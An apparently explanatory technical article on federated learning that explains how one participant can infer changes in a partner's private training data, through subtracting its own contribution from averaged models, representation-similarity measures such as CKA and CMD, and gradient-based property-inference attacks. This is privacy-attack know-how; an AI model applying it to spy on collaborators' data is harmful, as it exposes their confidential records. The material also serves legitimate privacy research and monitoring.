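# Detecting changes in a collaborator's training data from gradients and internal representations

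## What one collaborator can see of another's data

Several organisations can train one machine-learning model together without showing each other their data. Each keeps its records on its own machines, trains a copy of the model there and sends only the trained copy to a central computer, which averages the copies and sends the result back. The shared model changes a little every time someone trains on their records, so a participant who keeps the successive versions can track how it changes. If a factory in the group switches to a new product, or a hospital buys a new scanner, the model may start to change differently. Detecting a change in a collaborator's training data means inferring it from the changes in the shared model, without seeing the data.

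This arrangement is called federated learning, a term McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, whose photos and typed messages are often too private or too large to upload. They called the participating devices clients and the coordinating computer the server, and researchers now also use these terms when the participants are hospitals or companies.

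### How the clients build one model

A model in this sense is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. A factory's model might take the sensor log of one production run as its input $x$ and return the probability that the finished component is defective. The adjustable numbers are the parameters, or weights; one of the small digit-reading networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 of them. Write $w$ for the whole list. The loss $\ell(x,y;w)$ is an error score, low when the output for $x$ lies close to the correct label $y$ (here, what quality control found) and high when it does not. A client $k$ that holds $n_k$ examples has the average loss

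$$F_k(w)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell(x_i,y_i;w).$$

Training aims to lower the average loss $F_k(w)$. The gradient $\nabla F_k(w)$ gives, for each parameter, how steeply this loss rises as that parameter increases. The client therefore takes a small step in the opposite direction, $w \leftarrow w-\eta\nabla F_k(w)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and repeats from the new $w$. In practice it computes each gradient on a small batch of examples and may go through its whole dataset several times before it reports back.

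A client's gradient is an average over its own examples, so it changes when the examples change. An observer can learn about the data only through this dependence. McMahan and colleagues note that in a text model that takes word counts as input, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. The gradient of a dense network is harder to interpret because it mixes the contributions of many examples.

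One cycle of the joint procedure is a round. The server sends the current global model $w_t$ to the clients; each trains it on local data and ends up with its own version $w_{t+1}^k$; the server collects these and averages them. The standard averaging rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k,\qquad n=\sum_{k=1}^{K}n_k.$$

A client with twice as many examples counts twice as much in the average. McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging networks parameter by parameter gives a usable model. They trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on a separate set of 600 images. Averaging two networks that had started from different random weights gave a bad model, but when both had started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg always meets the second condition, since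 all clients start each round from the same $w_t$. This shared start also makes it meaningful for an observer to subtract one client's copy from another, because parameter number 5,000, for example, plays a comparable role in every copy.

If each client takes only one step per round, on all its data, the difference between two successive global models is exactly the averaged gradient times $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With more local training, the difference is only a proxy for that gradient. A client that goes twice through 6,400 examples in batches of 64 takes 200 steps. Its update (the difference between its parameters before and after training) is the sum of those steps, each using a gradient computed at slightly different parameter values.

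### Millions of phones, or a few firms

The original setting, with phones, is now called cross-device federated learning. Google uses it for its Gboard keyboard. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give order-of-magnitude figures for this setting. The population is a million to ten billion devices, the server picks 50 to 5,000 of them for a round, and any one device will probably take part only once in training a given model. Cross-silo federated learning joins organisations, each with a large store of its own data. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of organisations at 2 to 100, almost always available and able to take part in every round. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also give a figure of fewer than a hundred, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) mentions networks with as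 few as two clients.

A change in one party's data is much harder to notice among phones than among four manufacturers. A different set of phones contributes to the global model each round, and averaging hides any single phone's contribution. The same four manufacturers contribute every round, so one of them can compare the model's latest change with the previous one and attribute a discrepancy to one of the other three. Cross-silo parties may also know each other's business rather well. In *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue*, Brunner and Montuoro (2024) use the term "industrial federated learning" for the case where these parties are potential competitors.

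For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people from client organisations, software platforms and research groups and found that adoption of cross-silo federated learning was still limited. The projects they heard about all ran under legal contracts, and every deployment had a single trusted coordinator that handled averaging and monitoring.

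### What arrives after each round

An observing client needs no special access. It follows the protocol like every other client and draws conclusions from what it receives. Security researchers call such a client "honest-but-curious". It accumulates three things on its disk.

The observing collaborator has the global weights $w_t$ from the start of each round. It should save them before its own training begins, because that training would obscure part of what the others contributed. Subtracting each saved copy from the next gives the global update, $w_{t+1}-w_t$. The observer can also run its own inputs through each copy and record the activations, the numbers that each layer produces on the way to the output. The vector of activations from one layer is that layer's representation of the input. If the observer runs the same inputs every time (a probe set), any difference in the representations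 comes from a change in the model.

A client that trains on changed data in round 11 affects the global model that the others receive at the start of round 12, so they see the effect with a lag. Comparing weights or representations takes two global models, while comparing one update with the next takes three, so an observer that relies on updates needs one more round before it can start. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, a survey of collaborative learning (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026), lists this kind of observation over time among the method's known leaks, because the sequence of averaged models can reveal when examples with a particular property first enter the training data, which no single model would.

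The server receives each client's model separately, unless the parties use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum. A client receives only the average, so it has to subtract its own contribution to isolate the combined contribution of the others.

### Taking one's own share out of the average

With two equally weighted clients this is school arithmetic. The global model is half the observer's model plus half the target's, so

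$$w_{t+1}^{\text{target}}=2\,w_{t+1}-w_{t+1}^{\text{own}}.$$

The "own" weights are the ones the observer sent to the server after training, not the ones it received. Suppose a parameter starts the round at 0.40, the observer's training moves it to 0.50, and its value in the new global model is 0.42. The target must have sent 0.34, so its update for that parameter was −0.06. The observer can do the same for every parameter to recover the target's complete model, then run its probe set through that model too. The recovery is exact up to rounding if the server does plain averaging and nobody adds noise for privacy.

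With $K$ equally weighted clients, the subtraction yields only the average of the other $K-1$:

$$\bar w_{t+1}^{\text{others}}=\frac{K\,w_{t+1}-w_{t+1}^{\text{own}}}{K-1}.$$

The observer cannot separate the other clients' models from each other using this one average. Averaging also dilutes a change at any one of them. With two clients, the subtraction doubles the signal from a shift in the target's model. With ten, the shift appears at a tenth of its size in the global model and at a ninth after the subtraction, so the signal is barely stronger, though the subtraction still removes any fluctuation from the observer's own training.

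Brunner and Montuoro write that the observer need only know how many clients take part in the round, which is true when all datasets are the same size. Under the general FedAvg rule, the observer also has to know its own share of the data, $p=n_{\text{own}}/n$, and the formula becomes $(w_{t+1}-p\,w_{t+1}^{\text{own}})/(1-p)$. In the earlier example, the parameter was 0.50 for the observer and 0.34 for the target. If the target holds three quarters of the data, the global value is 0.38, and an observer who wrongly assumes an even split computes 0.26 for the target instead of 0.34. A constant error of this kind might be tolerable if the observer only looks for changes. But if the target collects more of the same data, its weight in the average rises, and its model would appear to have changed to an observer still using the old share.

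### Ways for data to change

Data for a prediction task consist of pairs of input and label, and one can split their joint distribution in two ways: $P(x,y)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$. The usual kinds of shift differ in which factor moves. For the factory that predicts defects from sensor logs:

- Label shift changes how common each class is, $P(y)$, while each class looks the same as before. The factory starts making an unfamiliar component and its defect rate goes from 2% to 5%, but a defective run leaves the same kind of sensor log as it always did.
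- Covariate shift changes the inputs, $P(x)$, while the relation of input to label stays the same. A new alloy needs a hotter furnace, so high temperature readings become more frequent, yet a run with any given set of readings is as likely to fail as it was.
- Concept drift changes the relation between input and label. Quality control tightens its tolerances, and runs with logs that used to go with a pass now get the label "defective".

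The listed types of shift overlap, because label shift can also change $P(y\mid x)$. Suppose a certain vibration pattern occurs in half of all defective runs and in 5% of sound ones. At a defect rate of 2%, a run with that pattern is defective about 17% of the time; at 5%, about 34%. Label shift alone has doubled $P(y\mid x)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia during an epidemic. The term "concept drift" is therefore best reserved for changes in the relation between input and label that class frequencies do not explain. Brunner and Montuoro define their shifts as changes in $P(x)$ or $P(y)$ that leave $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged. This works when the input determines the label, since a clear image of a seven is a seven however rare sevens are, but it would exclude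 most label shifts in noisy tasks like defect prediction.

Terminology also varies between papers. Avent and colleagues use "concept drift" for a change in how a given class looks, $P(x\mid y)$, and "concept shift" for a change in $P(y\mid x)$. They add that real federated datasets probably mix several of these effects, whereas most experiments split an existing dataset by label.

All of these terms can describe either a standing difference between clients' data or a change in one client's data during training. Most of the federated literature is about standing differences, which matter less here. For example, a hospital in a polluted area sees more respiratory disease than one in clean air from the first day of training. Such differences make a joint model harder to train, but they produce no event to detect. McMahan and colleagues mention datasets that grow and shrink as a practical problem,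 but they give every client in their experiments a fixed dataset. Brunner and Montuoro instead assume that each client trains for some rounds on one chunk of data and then swaps it for the next. Normally the new chunk follows the same distribution as the old. The observer wants to detect when it doesn't, and has to distinguish that change from the standing differences between clients.

### Fixed data, moving model

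Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have good tools for detecting distribution shift when they can look at the data. Black-box shift estimation, a method from Lipton and colleagues, uses a fixed, previously trained classifier. In their example, a pneumonia classifier is trained in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease, and in January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. Because the classifier is the same, the increase must come from a change in the patients.

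Under label shift, one can also estimate the new class frequencies. Suppose that, on old data with known labels, a fixed classifier flags 80% of defective components and 10% of sound ones. If it flags 17% of this month's components, the true defect rate $q$ satisfies $0.8q+0.1(1-q)=0.17$, which gives $q=10\%$. With more classes, one solves a linear system whose coefficients come from the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class when each class is true). The matrix must be invertible, and the old data must contain every class that occurs in the new data. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as its error rates within each class stay the same, though a better classifier needs less data.

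*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways of running such a test on images of digits and everyday objects. The methods differed in how they condensed each image into a few numbers and in which statistical test they applied to old and new samples. The best method overall was to feed the images to an already trained classifier and compare its output probabilities. With 100 new samples, it detected 47% of the simulated shifts, against 36% for the same type of test on raw pixels. With 10,000 samples, it detected 79%. Large shifts were detected 54% of the time with only 20 samples, while small ones took 10,000 samples to reach that rate. Some detectable shifts did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, for example when the new images showed objects from the opposite side.

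A client in federated learning cannot run any of these tests, because they all require samples of the new data, which the other party keeps private. The observer can instead reverse the roles of data and model, keeping its own inputs fixed while the model changes. Brunner and Montuoro state this reversal explicitly and observe that ordinary validation already works this way, testing a new model each round on fixed held-out data. Validation reduces the comparison to an average error score, but the observer can compare weights, updates or whole representations. Its probe inputs need not come from the target. Firms that find it worthwhile to train a model together presumably have similar data, so the observer's own examples should exercise the parts of the network that the target's data alter.

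When the model is fixed, a difference in its output distributions means that the data distributions differ, apart from sampling error, because identical data distributions give identical output distributions. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any fixed classifier and any kind of shift. If the inputs are fixed instead, a difference in outputs shows only that the model has changed, and a model in training changes every round anyway. It changes because it is still improving, because clients draw their batches in random order, and because new data routinely replace old data. The observer therefore has to learn what a normal round looks like and then look for one that departs from it. Whether a shift in the target's data can be distinguished from these ordinary changes is an empirical question. Brunner and Montuoro acknowledge that this is not obvious, given how much chance there is in training,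 and rely on experiments to show it.

### Spying and monitoring

A manufacturer could also use the same calculation to learn that a competitor has changed its production, and when, which is the threat Brunner and Montuoro describe.

It could also serve a partner with a legitimate interest in what data goes into the joint model. The contracts that Kuo and colleagues heard about set out what data the parties expect of each other and the penalties for violations, but no party can inspect another's raw data. If a hospital's scanner drifts out of calibration, or a bank changes what it labels as fraud without telling the others, everyone who uses the joint model is affected, and changes in the model may be the only evidence the other parties get.

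## How the change in a model is measured

After each round, the observer has two long lists of weights, updates or representations, one from the previous round and one from the current round. To notice a shift, the observer has to reduce the two lists to a single score that it can plot over the rounds and check for a jump. The many ways to compute this score often give conflicting results because each leaves out some kind of difference.

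### Direction and distance

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists $a$ and $b$ of equal length:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ is $\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, where $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Multiplying either list by a positive number doesn't change the cosine. If a client keeps its data but doubles its learning rate, its update becomes roughly twice as long and points in roughly the same direction, so the cosine barely changes.

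Euclidean distance, $\|a-b\|$, depends on both the direction and the size of the vectors. For matrices, it is called the Frobenius distance. Its drawback is that updates usually shrink as training converges, so the distance between them falls even when nobody's data have changed.

Cosine similarity has a different weakness when applied to whole weight vectors, because the large part that the old and new weights share dominates the score. Suppose the weights have length 10 and a round adds a perpendicular update of length 0.1. The cosine between the old and new weights is 0.99995. Doubling the update's length lowers the cosine only to 0.9998, while the Euclidean distance doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Comparing one update with the next removes the shared part and lets the score vary more.

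### When neurons need matching

Both measures compare entries by position, such as entry 17 in one model with entry 17 in the other, which makes sense only if the entry plays the same role in both. It may not in separately trained networks, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. A layer of 128 neurons has more than $10^{215}$ equivalent orderings, and training from a different random start could lead to any of them. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as a lack of any natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks.

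Successive global models are much easier to compare. Each starts from the previous model's weights and changes only slightly, so a given neuron very likely has the same function as it did one round earlier. The averaging experiment by McMahan and colleagues is consistent with this. An observer can therefore apply cosine similarity or Euclidean distance without first matching neurons. Matching would be necessary if the observer compared the global model with a network it had trained alone from a different starting point, or if the parties restarted from new random weights.

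Orthogonal Procrustes distance does the matching as part of the measurement. Let $X$ and $Y$ be representations from two models, with one row per probe input and one column per neuron. The method looks for the rotation $R$ (reflections count too) that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$, and measures the distance that remains:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{R^\top R=I}\|Y-XR\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*.$$

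The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Reordering the neurons is a special case of a rotation, so it does not change the Procrustes distance. Rotations that mix neurons with each other do not change it either.

The permitted rotations include leaving $X$ unchanged, so the Procrustes distance cannot exceed the plain Frobenius distance. For successive global models, the gap between these distances measures the part of the change that a rotation can undo. It isn't obvious whether an observer should discard that part, because the rotation could be random noise from training or evidence of the target's new data.

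Brunner and Montuoro apply cosine similarity, central moment discrepancy and a "procrustes distance" to a competitor's contribution. The formula they print for the procrustes distance is the Frobenius distance $\|A-B\|_F$, with no rotation.

### Comparing how two models relate the same inputs

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids matching neurons altogether. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks that had started from different random weights. First one subtracts each neuron's average over the probe inputs. Then one builds, for each model, a table of how similar it makes every pair of inputs. With the ordinary inner product as the measure of similarity, these tables are $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and linear CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

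$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

CKA is high if both models place sevens near ones and far from eights in the same proportions, even if different neurons encode the digits or the two layers have different numbers of neurons. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by one constant does not change CKA, because the relative similarities in the table stay the same, but stretching some directions more than others does change it.

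Kornblith and colleagues considered that last property essential. Earlier measures were built on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the activations correlate most strongly. CCA scores stay the same under any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every full-rank representation once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs. Such a measure would be useless for a layer of 1,000 neurons tested with 500 probe inputs.

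### Comparing distributions of values

One can also drop the positions and ask whether two collections of values look like samples from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, as the largest difference in averages that any function $f$ from a chosen class $\mathcal F$ can produce:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_{x\sim p}f(x)-\mathbb E_{y\sim q}f(y)\big).$$

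Nobody has to search through the functions. For the classes that Gretton and colleagues use, the answer follows from a kernel $k$, a formula for how similar two values are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y)+\mathbb E\,k(y,y').$$

The primes mark a second, independent draw from the same distribution. MMD is large when values resemble others from their own sample more than those from the other sample. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly as two values move apart, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Simpler kernels lack this guarantee. A linear kernel compares only means, and a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis (tail weight).

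Gretton and colleagues also provide significance tests, which assume independent samples. An observer that runs the same probe inputs through two successive models doesn't have independent samples, so it can use MMD as a score but can't assume the significance thresholds are accurate.

Central moment discrepancy, or CMD, compares the shapes of the distributions step by step. Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*, define the version for practical use as

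$$\mathrm{CMD}_K(X,Y)=\frac{\|\mathbb E(X)-\mathbb E(Y)\|_2}{|b-a|}+\sum_{k=2}^{K}\frac{\|C_k(X)-C_k(Y)\|_2}{|b-a|^k}.$$

All values lie between $a$ and $b$, and $C_k(X)$ contains, for each neuron, the average of $(x-\text{mean})^k$. The second central moment is the variance, the third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth is highly sensitive to values far from the mean. The first term compares the means because the first central moment is always zero.

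CMD takes less computation than MMD because it needs no pairwise comparisons. For samples of sizes $n$ and $m$, its running time grows with $n+m$, while the standard form of MMD needs about $n^2+nm+m^2$ kernel values. If the sample is all the weights of a network with 1.2 million parameters, MMD requires trillions of kernel values and CMD requires a few passes through the list. For a probe set of a thousand inputs, the difference hardly matters. Gretton and colleagues also give a variant of MMD that runs in linear time but needs more data for the same error rate.

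Zellinger and colleagues designed CMD for domain adaptation, where a network learns from labelled data of one kind and has to work on unlabelled data of another. They penalised the network during training if its hidden activations differed between, say, book reviews and reviews of kitchen appliances. Over twelve such pairs, average accuracy was 75.2% without a penalty, 78.1% with MMD and 79.8% with CMD. Using only the first moment or the first two was often worse than using five, but any limit from three to seven gave accuracies within 0.5% of those at five. These results give more reason to include the third moment than the fifth, but they come from using CMD as a training penalty, so they do not show whether it is a good detector.

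Zellinger and colleagues chose central moments over raw ones because a small shift in the mean can change raw moments a lot. *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment* (Zellinger, Moser and colleagues, 2017) explains this in more detail. For example, adding 0.1 to values with a mean of 10 raises the average of their squares by about 2, though the shape of the distribution stays the same. The averages of higher powers rise even more. Subtracting the mean first confines the effect of such a shift to the first term.

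### When CMD is a proper distance

A proper distance, or metric, is zero only between identical things. Zellinger and colleagues prove that CMD has this property if all values lie in a fixed bounded interval and the sum runs over infinitely many moments, including mixed moments, which multiply the values of different neurons. The practical version keeps the values bounded but stops the sum at $K=5$, so it is a pseudo-metric, which may be zero for distributions that differ only in higher moments. It also leaves out mixed moments, so it compares neurons one at a time. Two neurons that used to be active on the same inputs could become active on different ones, and CMD would stay at zero as long as each neuron's own distribution remained the same.

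The interval also sets the weights in the sum. Sigmoid neurons produce values between 0 and 1, so $|b-a|=1$ and every weight equals 1. Brunner and Montuoro also use the formula without weights, but on networks with ReLU activations, which have no upper limit. Which moments affect the sum most then depends on the scale of the values. If the entries in a list are around 0.001, as they may well be in an update, the term of order $k$ shrinks roughly as $0.001^k$, and even a modest difference in means outweighs all the higher-order terms. If the entries are well above 1, the fifth moment can easily dominate. Scaling the lists to a common range first would avoid both problems.

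### An example by hand

Let $A=(-1,-1,1,1)$ and $B=(-2,0,0,2)$. Both have mean 0, and their third and fifth moments are zero by symmetry. The average square is 1 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, which adds 1 to the CMD. The average fourth power is 1 for $A$ and $(16+0+0+16)/4=8$ for $B$, which adds 7. Without interval weights, the CMD up to the fifth moment is therefore 8, and seven eighths of it comes from the fourth moment. With the weights for the interval from −2 to 2, the CMD is $1/16+7/256\approx0.09$, and the fourth moment's share drops to about 30%.

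For the cosine, the products of matching entries add up to 4 and the lengths are 2 and $\sqrt8$, which gives $4/(2\sqrt8) \approx 0.71$. The table gives every measure for $A$ against three orderings of the four numbers in $B$. For Procrustes distance and CKA, each list represents the activations of one neuron on four probe inputs.

| Measure | B = (−2, 0, 0, 2) | B = (2, 0, 0, −2) | B = (−2, 2, 0, 0) |
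|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 4.47 | 3.46 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 2 | 2 | 3.46 |
| Linear CKA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| CMD to order 5, no weights | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The second ordering is the first with all signs reversed. For a single neuron this is a reflection, so Procrustes distance and CKA stay the same. Both change under the third ordering, which is not a reflection. MMD and CMD are the same in every column because they depend only on which values occur and how often.

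CMD cannot show which parameter changed when it is computed on a flattened vector of weights or updates. Suppose one round raises fifty weights by 0.01 and lowers fifty others by 0.01, and the next round does the reverse. The CMD between these two updates is zero, though their cosine similarity is −1. Updates from a shift towards odd digits and a shift towards even digits might differ in a similar way. CMD can still detect an update with an unusual spread or a few extreme entries.

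Zellinger and colleagues intended CMD to be applied to each neuron separately, over many inputs. Used this way, it loses only the information about which input produced which value. This doesn't work for weights, because one model provides only one value per parameter, so all the central moments would be zero and CMD would reduce to a multiple of Euclidean distance.

### Putting the measures to the test

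Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether popular similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do but not to other changes. They compared CKA, Procrustes distance and several forms of CCA, of which projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) did best. They centred each representation and scaled it to length 1 before computing Procrustes distance, so their version also excludes differences in overall size.

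The first tests were two simple checks on BERT, a family of language models. In one, a good measure should give a small distance between corresponding layers of two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. PWCCA failed this check because it placed layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of the first network.

In the second check, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with those along which the activations vary least. They recorded when each measure's distance between the original and reduced layers first exceeded its distance between two networks with different random starts. With CKA, this happened only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations to judge the sentiment of sentences had fallen from 80% to 63%,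 where guessing gives 50%. The share of components deleted was about 85% for Procrustes distance (accuracy 70%) and about 55% for PWCCA (accuracy 75%).

For the main test they collected sets of representations that varied in depth, random seed or number of deleted components. In each set they took the representation with the best accuracy as a reference and checked whether those further from it also differed more in accuracy. The benchmark has 30,480 examples in total. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement between distance and difference in accuracy. These are the results for the language models:

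| What varied | What accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment, from one layer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment, from one layer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unusual sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
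| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Number stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance rarely came first, but it was never far behind on the tests where any measure did well. Its average over the language tests was 0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and on image networks it did as well as CKA. It was surprisingly steady but not clearly better than the other measures. All the measures failed on the last two language tests and on a similar one with corrupted images.

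The HANS result is encouraging for an observer with only its own probe inputs, because the distances Ding and colleagues computed on ordinary sentence pairs still predicted, to a degree, how differently the models would behave on unusual ones. But none of their networks differed in training data, so their test does not show which measure responds best to a shift in a partner's data. They suggest varying the number of training examples and shuffling labels in future work. The good record of Procrustes distance also may not carry over to the Frobenius distance that Brunner and Montuoro's formula describes.

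*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, adds tests with groups of models designed to be similar within each group and different between groups. Models from before and after a data change would make a suitable pair of groups.

### How far to trust CKA

Ding and colleagues trace CKA's insensitivity to its formula, which squares the singular values of the representations. If one model's activations have singular values 10 and 1 along two directions, and the next model's have 10 and 2 along the same directions, the weaker singular value has doubled but CKA is still 0.9996. The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both sets of activations to norm 1, is 0.0095, about twenty times CKA's departure from 1. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirms the pattern with a proof that the effect on CKA of perturbing a single principal component grows with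 the square of that component's variance. For a close relative of Procrustes distance, the effect grows only in proportion to the variance. CKA is therefore a poor choice if a partner's shift mainly affects weak directions.

Two papers bound how far any small change can lower CKA. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to recognise whether one language model derives from another, shows that $1-\mathrm{CKA}\le2\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in the table of similarities between inputs. A change of 5% in that table therefore lowers CKA by at most 0.005. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a similar bound for changes in the activations themselves. This insensitivity helps with recognising related models, because their scores stay close to 1. Successive global models are very closely related, so their CKA will also stay close to 1.

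CKA can still work as a detector despite this squaring, because an observer compares each round with ordinary rounds, and the squaring applies to both. If a shift makes the change in the representation twice as large as usual, CKA's departure from 1 becomes roughly four times as large as usual, even if it appears only in the fourth decimal place. CKA's insensitivity to weak directions seems the more serious limitation, because comparing with earlier rounds cannot correct for it.

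A lower CKA can also have harmless causes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating some of a representation's features, which adds no information, can push linear CKA towards zero. High CKA is more informative and implies high similarity on a scaled form of Procrustes too. Duplication is mostly a concern when comparing unrelated networks, since the global model keeps its architecture from round to round. Davari and colleagues found, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts, that moving the activations of one subset of inputs together can change CKA considerably, even if what the network computes doesn't change. This is closer to the observer's situation. A label shift could conceivably move one class's activations in this way, which would make CKA more responsive to it, but an ordinary round of training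 could do the same.

The number of probe inputs also affects the measurement. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* warns that CKA approaches 1 when a layer has many more neurons than there are probe inputs, even for random matrices. This happens because, with so many neurons, any two inputs are almost equally dissimilar, so all tables of similarities look alike. The paper recommends a debiased version, which ranges from −1 to 1. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most variants of CKA became stable at about 10,000 ImageNet images, while one with a narrow Gaussian kernel needed 30,000. Those figures come from comparing different image models. An observer that runs the same few hundred inputs through every global model has a steadier comparison, but should still use the debiased version if the layer is wide.

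## Inferring when a property enters a partner's data

Similarity scores can show that the shared model has moved by an unusual amount, but they don't identify what changed in the data. An observer who knows which change to look for can train a classifier to recognise it. In an early demonstration, *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) used such a classifier on a partner's updates to tell whether the partner's photos showed a certain person, and when that person first appeared.

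Security researchers use the term "property inference" for deducing a fact about a dataset, or part of one, rather than about a single record. The first attacks targeted finished models. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, Ateniese and colleagues first tried property inference on older kinds of classifier, and Ganju and colleagues extended it to neural networks. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) describes the procedure. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, and then trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters. Each shadow model is one training example for the second classifier, so every example requires a complete training run.

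Property inference takes much less computation in federated learning. The observer receives a new snapshot of the model every round and can use a single gradient computed on that snapshot as a training example for a property classifier. Melis and colleagues trained their property classifiers in less than a minute on average, without a graphics processor.

### Building the classifier

Most of their experiments use a simpler protocol than FedAvg. In each round, which they call an iteration, every client computes the gradient on one batch of its data, and the server adds up the gradients and takes one step. With two clients, the observer subtracts its own gradient from the sum to get the target's gradient on one batch, typically 32 photos.

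The observer also needs auxiliary data, meaning examples of its own that it can sort into those with the property and those without. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Save the global model at the start of the iteration.
2. Draw one auxiliary batch with the property and one without. Compute the gradient of the joint model's ordinary loss on each, using the saved model, and label the two gradients accordingly.
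3. Repeat this over many iterations, then train a binary classifier on the labelled gradients.
4. Feed the target's observed gradients to the classifier. It returns a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the target's batch had the property.

The loss in step 2 depends on the correct answer to the joint model's task, so the auxiliary examples need labels for that task as well as for the property.

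A gradient has one entry per model parameter, which is too many for a classifier to process quickly. Melis and colleagues divided the entries into blocks and kept only the largest value in each (max pooling). They tried several classifiers on the shortened gradients, and a random forest, which here combined the predictions of 50 decision trees, did best.

They report most results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen batch with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

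On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photos, the joint model learned tasks such as telling men from women or detecting a smile. The observer tried to infer whether the people in a batch were of a certain race or wore glasses. Across 16 combinations of task and property, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1.0, although the correlation between property and task label stayed between -0.16 and 0.16. Half of the target's batches consisted entirely of photos with the property, which favoured the observer.

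Properties were harder to detect in mixed batches. When the property was the presence of one person and half the photos in the batch showed other people, the AUC stayed above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. Text leaked more than photos did, and the observer could identify the author of restaurant and business reviews with an AUC above 0.95 for all ten authors, even when only 30% of the reviews in a batch were by that author.

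### Why the gradient contains irrelevant facts

A network that learns to tell men from women has no use for sunglasses, so one might expect its gradients to carry no trace of them. The formula for the gradient shows why they do. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from neuron $j$ in one layer to neuron $i$ in the next. For a single example,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i\,h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $\delta_i$ is the error passed back to neuron $i$, which measures how fast the loss rises as that neuron's total input rises. The error depends on how well the network did its task. The activation depends on whatever neuron $j$ responds to, whether or not it bears on the task.

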